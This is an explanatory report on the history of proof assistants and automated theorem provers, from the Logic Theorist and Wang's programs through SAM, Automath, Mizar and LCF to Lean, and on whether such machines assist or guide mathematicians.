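# Proof assistants and the expectation that machines would guide mathematicians

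## What is a proof assistant, and what would it mean for one to guide a mathematician?

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks every step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules. The proof has to be written in a precise symbolic language, which used to be done by a person and is now often done by an AI model. Proof assistants date from around 1970, and programs that search for proofs without human help go back to the 1950s. Some people predicted that machines would one day lead mathematical research, while others wanted a dependable tool that stayed under human direction. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now search for proofs too, and their results test both expectations. Judging the outcome requires some knowledge of how a machine checks a proof and a consistent definition of leading.

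### Axioms, rules and formal proofs

A proof starts from axioms, which are statements accepted at the outset. A rule of inference is a fixed pattern for deriving a new statement from earlier ones. The best-known rule, modus ponens, lets one infer B from A and "if A then B". Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives a definition from about a century ago, which he credits to David Hilbert, in which a proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Each Aᵢ either is an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. The list proves its last statement, Aₙ.

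With the axioms "12 is a multiple of 4" and "if 12 is a multiple of 4, then 12 is even", a formal proof can consist of those two lines followed by "12 is even". Checking it only requires comparing the shapes of the lines, not understanding what "even" means, so a machine can do it.

Mathematicians discovered in the early twentieth century that real mathematics fits into such a scheme. Avigad (2023), in *Mathematics and the formal turn*, points to two early systems (Ernst Zermelo's axioms for set theory and the type theory of Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead) and to Kurt Gödel's 1931 remark that they captured all the methods of proof then in use. Hardly anybody writes that way, though. Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, knows of no mathematician who has submitted a paper strictly in Hilbert's format.

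The obstacle is that proofs from the bare axioms are long. In *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer*, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard (2024) illustrates this with the school identity (x + y)³ = x³ + 3x²y + 3xy² + y³. Multiplying out the left side gives eight terms. The proof must then apply the commutative and associative laws repeatedly to reorder the terms and move the brackets, steps that a textbook would leave out.

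### Provers and assistants

An automated theorem prover receives some axioms and a statement, and searches for a proof by itself. In Buzzard's example, the program gets the axioms for a group (a set with an operation that one can undo, such as the rotations of a cube) and has to prove the formula (ab)⁻¹ = b⁻¹a⁻¹. These provers usually work in a simple theory with a simple logic. A proof assistant has a logic rich enough for current research mathematics, but in the classic arrangement the user has to type in the key ideas. The two can work together. In the proof assistant Isabelle, a command nicknamed "hammer" sends an intermediate claim to automated provers and then tries to turn their answer into a proof that Isabelle accepts.

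*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) treats "proof assistant", "theorem prover" and "interactive theorem prover" as synonyms. The systems it lists include Automath (one of the oldest), Mizar, Metamath, HOL Light, Isabelle, Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025) and Lean. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while he was at Microsoft, and it is now the most popular of these systems among mathematicians.

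In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says his main reason for using Lean is Mathlib, its shared library of formal mathematics. According to Hales, Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors. Anyone can cite these theorems in a new proof without proving them again.

Lean is based on type theory rather than the set theory most mathematicians learn. In type theory every expression has a type, and the rules for types don't allow statements about whether a collection contains itself, which Russell's paradox of 1901 depends on. Hales cites a 1997 result of Benjamin Werner to reassure readers used to set theory. Werner showed that one can translate ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory, provided one adds some axioms about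 very large infinite sets.

### A short proof in Lean

Martin Davis's 1954 program, one of the first to prove theorems, proved that the sum of two even numbers is even. Proving this is still a beginner's exercise. The version below adapts an example from *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lean's official textbook.

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
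    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hn
  exists j + k
  rw [hj, hk]
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line defines "n is even" as an abbreviation for "there is a k such that n equals 2 times k", where n and k are natural numbers.

The statement comes next and runs from `theorem` to `:=`. It contains the theorem's name, `sum_even`, two natural numbers, m and n, and the assumptions that m is even (`hm`) and that n is even (`hn`). The conclusion, that m + n is even, follows the last colon before `:=`. An author who has no proof yet can write `sorry` after `:=`, and Lean will accept the file with a warning.

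The word `by` introduces tactics, and each remaining line is a tactic. Tactics are instructions that tell Lean how to build the proof. Lean's textbook compares them to the phrases mathematicians use on paper to tell a reader how to find a proof, such as "unfold the definition" or "apply the previous lemma". While the author works, a side window shows the current assumptions and the remaining goal.

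The two `obtain` lines use the assumptions that m and n are even. If m is even, it is twice some number. The first line names that number j and labels the equation m = 2 * j as `hj`. The second does the same for n, with k and `hk`.

The line `exists j + k` contains the one idea in the proof. To show that m + n is even, the author must provide a number whose double is m + n, and chooses j + k. The goal is now the equation m + n = 2 * (j + k).

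The tactic `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces one side of a known equation with the other. With `hj` and `hk`, it turns the goal into 2 * j + 2 * k = 2 * (j + k). The last line uses `Nat.mul_add`, a previously proved library lemma that a * (b + c) = a * b + a * c for all natural numbers. Rewriting with this lemma multiplies out the right-hand side, so both sides become 2 * j + 2 * k and the tactic closes the goal.

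The tactics together build a complete formal proof, far more detailed than the five lines on the screen. As a further check, a part of Lean called the kernel automatically goes through this proof. If the kernel accepts it, a double blue tick appears beside the theorem.

A shorter proof relies more on the library. ZIB (2024), a research institute in Berlin, works through the same theorem for the integers in its introduction to Lean. The search command `exact?` suggests a one-line proof that uses an existing Mathlib lemma about even sums. The kernel accepts this proof as well as the longer one, but a reader learns much less from it.

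### What the kernel guarantees

*Type Checking in Lean 4* defines the kernel as a program with only the machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check that they are correct. The tactics around it can be large, sophisticated and faulty. According to Lean's reference manual, this doesn't threaten soundness, because every tactic must produce a full proof for the kernel to check. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it cannot get a wrong one accepted as long as the kernel is sound. Those who distrust the kernel can write an independent checker, which Buzzard describes as a program simple enough to go through by hand. Anyone who still worries about the compiler or the chip can write a second checker in a different language and run it on a different computer.

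On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of the statement "False", and the developers pushed a fix within about an hour, according to de Moura's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A separately written checker called nanoda did not have the bug. But Lean (2026) conceded in its release note that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, as Kumar had shown. Several independent checkers are much safer than one, but they do not guarantee that a proof is correct. Lean's manual recommends running several kernels on proofs from untrusted sources, a category that includes AI-generated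 proofs nobody has reviewed.

Leaving such bugs aside, acceptance means only that the formal statement follows from the axioms, through the definitions and earlier theorems in the file and its libraries. One command lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Three standard axioms are harmless, but any other should be examined closely, because users can add axioms and Lean cannot check whether a new one is consistent with the rest. If it is inconsistent, users can prove any statement, including false ones.

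None of this shows whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. Suppose the definition in the example above had been mistyped as n = k instead of n = 2 * k. Every number would then count as "even", so `sum_even` would be trivial to prove. The kernel would accept the proof, and the blue tick would appear next to a theorem that has nothing to do with even numbers.

Real mistakes in formal statements are subtler. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, Buzzard gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. Lean still compiles the statement without an error. People would discover this mistake because nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a statement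 too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof can succeed without revealing it.

Avigad sees little cause for concern about this when the theorem's statement is elementary, but calls for a careful audit when it builds on complex machinery. Buzzard cites a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, before any proof is written. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that even a correct statement and a correct formal proof do not necessarily show that the paper they came from is correct, since the formal argument may differ from the written one.

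### Why finding a proof is harder than checking one

A program can always finish checking a formal proof, but a search for one may never end. The program can check all possible formal proofs in order of length, and it will eventually find a proof of any statement that has one. If the statement has no proof, the search may run forever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can correctly determine, for every statement, whether it has a proof.

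A program that will find a proof "sooner or later" may take longer than the age of the universe, so in practice it has to search in a good order. Buzzard explains that this is harder than in chess because there are infinitely many possible next steps at any point in a proof, including applying any of thousands of lemmas. It is also hard to score a half-finished proof, so the program gets little indication of whether it is making progress. For a long time, people chose what to try next.

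### Assisting, guiding and replacing

Producing a published theorem involves at least four tasks: choosing the question, finding the route to a proof, checking the proof, and explaining it. One person may do all four, but they are different kinds of work, and a machine may be good at one and useless at another.

Choosing the question includes finding the concepts needed to state it, which can be the hardest part. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis recalls a theorem of his that he knew was true as soon as he conceived of it, and that he expected to be straightforward to prove. His effort had gone into sensing that something like it ought to hold and getting the definitions right.

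The route means the key ideas of the proof. In the example above, the key idea is the choice of j + k. The rewriting is routine, and a tactic that does it has not found the route. The kernel checks proofs, but checking is separate from explaining, because a proof can establish that a theorem is true without showing why. *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a post about AI and mathematics on the blog Computational Complexity, says that without a proof there is only a conjecture, and that a proof also gives an understanding of why the theorem holds.

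In this report, a machine assists when people choose both the question and the route, no matter how much of the checking it does. It guides when it supplies the question or the route and people follow. It replaces mathematicians when people do none of the four tasks. This last condition is deliberately strict, so a system that picked a problem, proved the theorem and checked the proof, but left a person to explain the result, would still count as guiding.

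By this measure, Lean assisted with the theorem on even numbers. Its kernel alone can only assist, because it only checks what it is given. A proof assistant can help guide mathematicians only when another part of the machine, an automated prover or a language model, supplies ideas that they then use. The same program can therefore be an assistant or part of a guide depending on the project, so each project has to be judged separately.

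This report uses its own standard for what counts as guiding, and its sources use "tool" and "guide" more loosely. Taylor calls Lean a "tool" and credits AI with making it practical for mathematicians to verify their papers. In 2024, Buzzard used "guide" in the opposite direction, describing the difficulty of guiding the machines towards a proof.

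## What did the first theorem-proving programs do, and what did their makers promise?

The American logician Martin Davis wrote his 1954 program for the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It dealt with statements about whole numbers that use addition and the phrases "for all" and "there is", but never multiply one variable by another. Mojżesz Presburger had found a decision procedure for this part of arithmetic in 1929, a method that always finishes and correctly determines whether a statement is true. The procedure removes the "there is" phrases one at a time until only routine arithmetic is left. For example, it replaces "there is a k such that n = k + k" with "n leaves no remainder on division by 2".

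The theorem on even numbers from the Lean example was about the hardest that Davis's program could prove. Presburger's procedure is very slow, and better programming cannot fully fix that. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that for some statements of this arithmetic, the running time of any decision procedure grows doubly exponentially with the length of the statement. A program could therefore use a procedure guaranteed to reach an answer and still fail in practice on all but the simplest statements.

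### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, working with the programmer Cliff Shaw at the RAND Corporation in California, gave up the guarantee of finding a proof whenever one exists. Their Logic Theorist of 1956 relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that often shorten a search but may miss a proof. They first considered geometry but, according to Moews and Shrager's *Executable Archaeology* (2026), soon switched to symbolic logic to avoid simulating diagrams. They took their theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Its second chapter is about statements built from letters such as p and q with ¬ (not), ∨ (or) and → (implies).

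The program started from the theorem it had to prove and worked backwards. It first looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that it could turn into the goal by replacing letters with other expressions. For example, one axiom of *Principia* is (p ∨ p) → p. Replacing p with ¬p gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. Since *Principia* defines A → B as ¬A ∨ B, this is the same as (p → ¬p) → ¬p, which is theorem 2.01.

If substitution failed, the program looked for a simpler statement from which the goal would follow. Theorem 2.55 is ¬p → ((p ∨ q) → q), which means that if p is false, then "p or q" implies q. An earlier theorem, 2.53, is (A ∨ B) → (¬A → B). Replacing A with p and B with (p ∨ q) → q turns the right-hand side of 2.53 into the goal. The program then only has to prove the left-hand side, p ∨ ((p ∨ q) → q), which is theorem 2.25. A 1963 version of the program found this proof after trying two rewritings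 of the goal that the proof did not use.

The remaining method was chaining. To prove a → c, the program looked for a known theorem a → b and made b → c its new goal, or looked for a known theorem b → c and made a → b its new goal. Each new goal could produce further goals, and the program stopped when it ran out of time or memory.

Before any computer could run the Logic Theorist, Herbert Simon's wife and children and some graduate students acted it out by hand, each playing one part of the program. It produced its first proof on a computer in August 1956, on RAND's JOHNNIAC. In the best-known experiment, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*. In each proof, it could use all the earlier theorems in the book, whether or not it had proved them.

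Moews and Shrager tested these results by running the old code. The 1956 version, which had never run on a computer, found correct proofs of 40 of the 52 theorems after Moews repaired several bugs. This is only loosely comparable with the original 38, because nobody seems to have recorded the time and memory limits of that experiment. The 1963 version, written for teaching, proved 33 theorems and a doubtful 34th. It also printed a proof of theorem 2.13, which Newell, Shaw and Simon had said their program could never prove. The proof used a rule of inference that is not valid in general, though it did no harm in this case. The program had no separate checker like Lean's kernel to catch such errors.

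The Logic Theorist's proof of theorem 2.85, which was not one of the 52, attracted the most attention. It was shorter than the proof in *Principia*, and Russell was delighted when Simon showed it to him. The program had found a proof that Whitehead and Russell had missed, though they had chosen the theorem and already proved it. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote up the result with "L. T." as first author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* did not publish it. *The Logic Theorist and its children* attributes this to the machine co-author. In another account, the journal's reason was that a new proof of an elementary theorem was not notable.

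### Wang's systematic method

Hao Wang, a logician then teaching at Oxford, wrote three programs at an IBM laboratory in the summer of 1958. He thought heuristics were the wrong tool for proving the Logic Theorist's theorems. Those theorems belong to propositional logic, which has decision procedures, and his *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) describes one that also produces a proof.

Each line of such a proof has two lists of statements, separated here by the sign ⊢. The line means that if everything on the left is true, then at least one thing on the right is true. Each rule removes one logical sign. Theorem 2.45, which the Logic Theorist took 12 minutes to prove, is that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false:

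```text
¬(P ∨ Q)  ⊢  ¬P
          ⊢  ¬P, P ∨ Q     move P ∨ Q to the right and drop its "not"
P         ⊢  P ∨ Q         move P to the left and drop its "not"
P         ⊢  P, Q          replace "or" on the right with a comma
```

P is on both sides of the last line, so that line is true whatever P and Q are. The lines, read upwards, are a proof of the theorem. Some rules produce two lines, and the program has to check both. From P ∨ Q ⊢ P, for example, it gets P ⊢ P, which is always true, and Q ⊢ P, which fails when Q is true and P is false. Those values give a counterexample to the original line. The first logical sign in a line determines the next step, so the program never has to guess, and every step makes the problem simpler.

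Wang's first program proved theorem 2.45 in about 3 seconds. It took about 6 seconds to prove theorem 2.31, while the Logic Theorist had stopped after 23 minutes without proving it. Wang's program proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes, and the more than 200 theorems in the first five chapters of *Principia* in about 37 minutes. The computer, an IBM 704, spent most of those 37 minutes reading and printing, and less than three minutes on the proofs.

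Newell, Shaw and Simon had argued that an automatic procedure might need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang replied that they had picked a particularly inefficient procedure for the comparison and had "failed even to kill the chicken with their butcher's knife". He also admitted that people might call his own comparison unfair, since the two approaches were so different. Newell, Shaw and Simon had offered the Logic Theorist as a model of how people solve problems, and its speed has little bearing on whether it was a good model. But Wang's results do show that proving these theorems was a poor way to demonstrate the value of heuristics. He thought heuristics should be tried where no efficient general method was available, as in number theory.

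Another of his programs worked on the next five chapters, where the theorems also contain "for all" and "there is". No decision procedure exists for this larger logic, called predicate logic, but Wang was surprised to find that all 158 theorems in those chapters belonged to a simple part of it that does have one. The 1958 program could prove 139 of them. By November 1959 an improved version proved all 158 in about four minutes. In *Computation, Logic, Philosophy*, a later collection of his essays, Wang gives the final total as more than 350 theorems in 8.4 minutes, with about 110 pages of printed proofs.

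Wang's remaining program of 1958 was an attempt to have the machine choose the theorems. It formed propositional logic formulas from the basic symbols, tested them, and stored the nontrivial theorems. In an hour it went through about 14,000 formulas and kept about 1,000. Wang was disappointed because his rules for recognising trivial theorems were too crude to reject enough of them.

### Gelernter's diagrams

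Heuristics had a better chance in elementary geometry, where the decision procedure Alfred Tarski had found was far too slow to use. In 1959 Herbert Gelernter of IBM had a working program that proved theorems of school geometry. Like the Logic Theorist, it worked backwards from the goal.

One way to prove that two line segments are equal is to find two congruent triangles (triangles of the same shape and size) in which the segments are corresponding sides. A figure with a few extra lines may contain dozens of pairs of triangles, most of them not congruent, and trying to prove those congruent wastes effort. Gelernter's program had a diagram in the form of coordinates. It measured each pair and discarded those that were not congruent in the diagram. The remaining pairs still needed a proof, since two triangles may look congruent in one drawing and not in another.

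The diagrams that Newell and Simon had wanted to avoid thus became the most useful part of the program. But few other areas of mathematics have diagrams that rule out false steps so easily, and the method was hard to apply elsewhere.

### Resolution and unification

John Alan Robinson published a method in 1965 that works for any subject one can state in predicate logic. It proves theorems by contradiction, using a single rule of inference called resolution. The user first writes the axioms and the negation of the theorem as clauses. A clause is a list of basic statements joined by "or", some of them with "not" in front. The rule infers "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". This is sound because B must hold if A is false, and C must hold if A is true. When the rule is applied to two clauses that directly contradict each other, such as "A" and "not A", the result is the empty clause, which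 means that the user's clauses cannot all be true.

In the example below, D(x, y) means "x divides y", and the task is to prove that 3 divides 60. Clause 1 is the general law that if x divides y and y divides z, then x divides z. Two other clauses state that 3 divides 12 and that 12 divides 60. Clause 4 is the negation of the theorem, that 3 does not divide 60.

```text
1.  ¬D(x, y) ∨ ¬D(y, z) ∨ D(x, z)
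2.  D(3, 12)
3.  D(12, 60)
4.  ¬D(3, 60)

5.  ¬D(3, y) ∨ ¬D(y, 60)     from 1 and 4, with x = 3 and z = 60
6.  ¬D(12, 60)               from 5 and 2, with y = 12
7.  (empty clause)           from 6 and 3
```

Assuming that 3 does not divide 60 has led to a contradiction, so 3 divides 60.

The program finds the values of x, y and z by unification, which compares two expressions and looks for replacements for their variables that make them identical, fixing no more than it has to. To match D(x, z) with D(3, 60), it must set x to 3 and z to 60, but it leaves y open. It sets y to 12 in the next step, when it matches D(3, y) with D(3, 12). Earlier methods for predicate logic usually put in particular values first and then looked for a contradiction. With three numbers and three variables, clause 1 alone has 27 versions with numbers filled in, and in most real problems there are infinitely many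 possible values.

Unification must also detect when no match exists. For instance, replacing x with an expression that contains x would never end. Moews and Shrager ran into this fault in the 1956 code of the Logic Theorist, which tried such a replacement and looped forever. They note that unification, often credited to Robinson, had essentially appeared in the French logician Jacques Herbrand's 1930 doctoral thesis.

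Robinson proved that if a set of clauses is contradictory, repeated resolution can always reach the empty clause. If the set is not contradictory, the program may run forever. Wang listed resolution among work he considered of neither theoretical nor practical interest, but Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk, in *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*, count unification among the ideas that greatly increased the power of automated provers. The example supports their view when it comes to choosing values, but a program using resolution still has to choose which clauses to combine.

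### Why the search explodes

Even with only four clauses, a program can make deductions it doesn't need. It can combine clause 1 with a copy of itself to get the law for a chain of three divisions: if w divides x, x divides y and y divides z, then w divides z. Combining that result with clause 1 gives the law for four, and so on without end. All these laws are true, but none is needed to show that 3 divides 60.

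Suppose that a program has 20 possible moves at each step and that the proof takes 10 steps. The number of paths is 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³. Wang's program formed and tested 14,000 formulas an hour. At that rate, trying every path would take more than 80,000 years. A computer that tried a million paths a second would need about four months, but about 130 years for a proof of 12 steps. A machine a thousand times as fast gets only two steps further in the same time.

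A good heuristic helps more than a faster computer. If it cuts the 20 possible moves at each step to 5, as Gelernter's diagram could in a favourable case, a 10-step proof leaves about 10 million paths, which the faster computer can search in 10 seconds. But a 20-step proof brings the number back up to about 10¹⁴. Pruning only postpones this growth, and research proofs written out in small logical steps are far longer than 20 steps.

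### Two kinds of promise

In 1958, while the Logic Theorist's results were still new, Simon and Newell published a paper on the future of problem-solving by computer. They predicted that a computer would discover a new theorem of real importance, and prove it, by 1968. Such a computer would find both what to prove and the proof, and it would be guiding mathematicians if they took up its theorem.

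No computer had discovered and proved a theorem of recognised importance by 1968. The nearest result was a 1966 lemma in lattice theory, but it came from SAM, a program that relied on a mathematician's guidance. Colton revisited the prediction decades later in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* and still found no such theorem.

The evidence available in 1958 gave little support for a ten-year deadline. The Logic Theorist had worked on theorems from a book, in a part of logic where a mechanical method was guaranteed to work, and it had failed to prove 14 of the first 52. Its proof of theorem 2.85 showed that a program could find something its makers did not know, but not that a program could recognise an important theorem, since the Logic Theorist did not choose which theorems to prove.

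Wang originally aimed to have a machine turn the proofs in textbooks, such as Edmund Landau's on the number system and G. H. Hardy's on calculus, into complete formal proofs. The textbook's author would supply the theorem and an outline of its proof, and the machine would fill in the routine steps. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* he expected computers to become useful to mathematicians sooner in this way than by proving new theorems. He thought that selecting interesting conjectures and useful definitions would be harder to mechanise. His programs for *Principia* were only preparation for the textbook project, because a machine has to handle the underlying logic before it can fill gaps in a calculus proof.

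This aim was modest only in the short term. The same paper anticipates machine proofs of difficult new theorems in the "not too remote future", and it ends with the expectation that machines will do much of the work that occupies research mathematicians. Wang wrote of "buying originality with plodding", meaning that a machine that could handle masses of detail might get far with less insight than a person needs.

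Wang also wrote that computers ought in the long run to produce "some fundamental change in the nature of all mathematical activity", a sentence historians have used to sum up the hopes of the whole field. Dick (2017) opens *After Math* with it, dating it to 1958 and not naming its author. Wang quotes it as his own and connects it with a paper he wrote up in 1959 and published in April 1960. Unlike Simon and Newell, he set no deadline, and machines that only filled gaps and checked proofs could bring about a "fundamental change" without taking the lead.

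### Why progress levelled off

According to Harrison and colleagues, the abilities of fully automatic provers began to level off after the first waves of new ideas. The search explosion explains much of this, but the early successes had also come from unusually easy theorems. Wang was encouraged to find that all the theorems of predicate logic in *Principia* belonged to a part of the logic that has a decision procedure, which suggested to him that most known theorems might be easy for machines too. But *Principia* proves these theorems at the start, as groundwork for the mathematics that follows, so they were a poor sample of what mathematicians prove.

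Late in 1959, Wang hoped to extend his methods to further parts of predicate logic, and he turned to an apparently simple class of formulas with only three quantifiers ("for all" or "there is"). He had conjectured that this class had a decision procedure, but he and his student A. S. Kahr then proved that it has none. In 1965 he set out seven examples for machines to prove, four of them from number theory, and suggested how to go about it. In a lecture written in 1982, he said he knew of nobody who had solved any of them on a computer.

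Using earlier results was a further difficulty. Wang's programs proved each theorem from scratch, which was quick enough for short statements of logic. He doubted that this could continue in more advanced subjects, where mathematicians constantly build on what others have proved. A program with a store of known theorems can find much shorter proofs, but each stored theorem adds a possible move at every step. If a thousand stored theorems raise the number of moves per step from 20 to 1,000, the search for a five-step proof has 10¹⁵ paths, about a hundred times as many as the search for a ten-step proof with 20 moves per step. The program then needs a good way to choose which theorem to try, and the heuristics of the 1960s did not provide one for mathematics in general.

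Mathematicians did have that sense, and by the late 1960s some researchers were designing programs that relied on it. SAM let a person step in and direct the search, while in Automath a person wrote the proof and the machine checked it.

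## Why did researchers build programs that the mathematician directs?

In 1961, when most researchers were still trying to make computers find proofs, John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, argued for using computers to check them. Harrison and colleagues quote his argument at length. He wanted computers to check new theorems and to check that programs and engineering systems meet their specifications. He also thought that a proof written for a computer might be shorter than one written for people, because a computer will do more work on each step than a human reader. If the checker could also search a little, mathematicians could use it to try out ideas that were "still quite vague".

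Paul Abrahams, McCarthy's student, began building such a checker at MIT. His goal in *The Proofchecker* (1961) was to check proofs as they appear in textbooks. For each step the user typed, the program tried to construct the formal steps behind it. It also recorded what remained to be proved, much as Lean's side window does now. Abrahams got as far as some theorems of *Principia Mathematica*, well short of ordinary textbook proofs.

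Researchers tried full automation first, even though checking looks much easier, because directing a proof requires a language for telling the machine what to do, and a convenient one is hard to design. Early computers also made it almost impossible to interact with a running program. A user might leave a job to run overnight and learn the next day that it had failed because of a typing error. Time-sharing, which let several people use one computer interactively, removed that obstacle during the 1960s, just as automatic provers were running into the search explosion.

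### SAM's Lemma

A group in Princeton built a series of five programs called SAM, short for Semi-Automated Mathematics. The group said its approach made the mathematician "an essential factor" in proving theorems. *CRT-Aided Semi-Automated Mathematics* (Bennett, Easton and colleagues, 1967) reports that SAM II left the user to find the whole proof, while later versions had a routine called AUTO-LOGIC, which derived consequences from a list of formulas, simplified them and discarded the trivial ones. The group had planned for users of SAM V to write out full proofs at the screen, but AUTO-LOGIC worked so well that users mostly watched it and intervened.

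The screen showed the current list of formulas, updated every second. With a light pen, the user could stop the program, add an axiom or delete an unproductive formula. The choice of starting formulas mattered a great deal, because AUTO-LOGIC derived trivial formulas if it was given too many or the wrong ones. Nobody had found a good general heuristic for pruning formulas, so the mathematician did it.

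In 1966 researchers used this arrangement to solve an open problem about lattices. A lattice is an ordered collection in which any two elements a and b have a join, a ∨ b (the smallest element above both), and a meet, a ∧ b (the largest element below both). One example consists of a point in space, all lines and planes through it, and space itself. In this lattice, the meet of two planes is the line they share, and the join of two lines is the plane containing them. It is also modular, meaning that it obeys a further law connecting joins and meets.

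A complement of a is an element whose meet with a is the smallest element of the lattice and whose join with a is the largest. An element can have many complements. In the example, all lines through the point that do not lie in a given plane are complements of that plane. Robert Bumcrot had asked about two elements a and b of a modular lattice that have only one complement each. He wanted to know whether a ∨ b and a ∧ b, if they have complements, must also have only one each.

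Bumcrot already knew how to build a complement x of a and a complement y of b from any complements of a ∨ b and a ∧ b. By SAM's Lemma, x ∧ y is the complement of a ∨ b that one started from. The answer to his question follows. Since a and b have only one complement each, x and y are the same whichever complements one starts from. Then x ∧ y is always the same too, so a ∨ b has only one complement. The same argument with x ∨ y shows that a ∧ b has only one complement.

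The plan was for the mathematician at the screen to lead SAM V through the elementary theory towards Bumcrot's published results, and perhaps to try this open question later. Long before that seemed likely, the mathematician noticed that AUTO-LOGIC had derived a formula that settled the question. Bennett and colleagues report that the mathematician had earlier made a reasonable effort to find the key steps and failed. They checked the machine's proof, found a more compact version, and credited the resulting theorem to "Oglesby, SAM V".

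People had chosen the question and steered the search, but SAM V supplied the decisive step, which a mathematician then used. In this one lemma, the program guided mathematics. It could not recognise that the formula was important, however, and without an expert watching, the lemma would have gone unnoticed in a long list. By 1988 the lemma had become a test problem for other programs, and the software archive Netlib (1988) distributed it in clause form.

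### Automath: a proof is an object with a type

N. G. de Bruijn, a professor of mathematics at Eindhoven in the Netherlands, developed Automath in 1967 and 1968. One inspiration was a very complicated proof that he had checked by hand, writing all the steps on a large sheet of paper and drawing lines to show where each assumption applied. With Automath, a machine did this kind of checking, while people still found the proofs.

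Its central idea is that a proof is an object with a type, just as 7 is an object of type "natural number". Every statement has a corresponding type, and the objects of that type are the proofs of the statement. A proof of "if p, then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. Modus ponens then amounts to applying a function to an input. Lean works on the same principle, so one can write the rule in a single line of Lean:

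```lean
example (p q : Prop) (f : p → q) (h : p) : q := f h
```

The line takes a proof `f` of p → q and a proof `h` of p, and gives `f h`, the result of applying `f` to `h`, as a proof of q. Lean works out the type of `f h` and compares it with q. Compilers for many programming languages make similar comparisons, for example to stop a programmer from multiplying a number by a word, so checking a proof becomes the same sort of routine task.

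The largest Automath project was L. S. van Benthem Jutting's translation of Landau's book on the number system, the first textbook on Wang's list. Wang had hoped that a machine would fill the gaps in the book, but Jutting had to write out the details himself. A Dutch research grant paid for five researchers and two programmers from 1975, but work on Automath effectively ended when de Bruijn retired in 1984.

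### Mizar: a proof is a text for people to read

Andrzej Trybulec proposed Mizar in Warsaw in 1973, while finishing a doctorate in topology. He started from the way mathematicians write. His team took a published topology paper and tried to design a language that could express it. Trybulec imagined authors writing papers directly in this language. A computer would check each paper, add its results to a large database and translate it into several natural languages. He admitted that this bordered on science fiction.

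In a simplified Mizar style, the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might read:

```text
assume A: m is even and n is even;
consider j such that B: m = 2 * j by A;
consider k such that C: n = 2 * k by A;
take j + k;
thus m + n = 2 * (j + k) by B, C;
```

Each line of the Mizar proof states a fact or introduces an object, and the labels after `by` show what justifies it, so a reader can follow the argument on paper. The Lean proof of the same theorem consists of commands such as `rw [hj, hk]`, and a reader has to run them, or imagine running them, to see how the goal has changed. Researchers call the Mizar style declarative and the command style procedural.

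Mizar began with the simplest propositional logic and grew slowly. Work on its library started in 1989, and by 2014 the library held about 1,200 connected articles by nearly 250 authors.

### LCF: a kernel that users cannot corrupt

Robin Milner, a British computer scientist, turned to interactive proof because he had written an automatic prover in Swansea and found it extremely hard to prove anything interesting with it. He later said that he was "more interested in amplifying human intelligence" than in artificial intelligence.

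Milner's first proof assistant, built at Stanford in 1972, had two serious defects. Stored proofs soon filled the computer's memory, and users could not add to the fixed set of commands. In Edinburgh, Milner and his colleagues fixed both problems by designing a new programming language, ML, around the needs of proof. The resulting system was Edinburgh LCF (Logic for Computable Functions).

In Edinburgh LCF, theorems have their own type, `thm`. A user's program can inspect theorems, but only a few protected functions, one for each basic rule of logic, can create them. The function for modus ponens, for example, takes the theorems "p implies q" and "p" and returns the theorem "q". Anything of type `thm` must have come from these rules, so the system can discard the steps that led to it. Mike Gordon, who worked on the system, compared this to erasing the early steps on a blackboard to make room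 for more.

Users could now write tactics as complicated as they liked, with the same protection against faulty tactics that Lean's kernel gives today. The mathematician kept control of the argument and could gradually hand over more of the routine work without trusting any of the new code.

Most later systems descend from these designs. Gordon adapted LCF to a richer logic for verifying computer hardware and called the result HOL. Lawrence Paulson started Isabelle in 1986 as a common framework for many logics, and it later acquired a readable proof language modelled on Mizar's. In France, Gérard Huet and Thierry Coquand began Coq in 1984 as a type checker in the tradition of Automath, and it gained LCF-style tactics in 1989. Lean also combines this kind of type checker with tactics.

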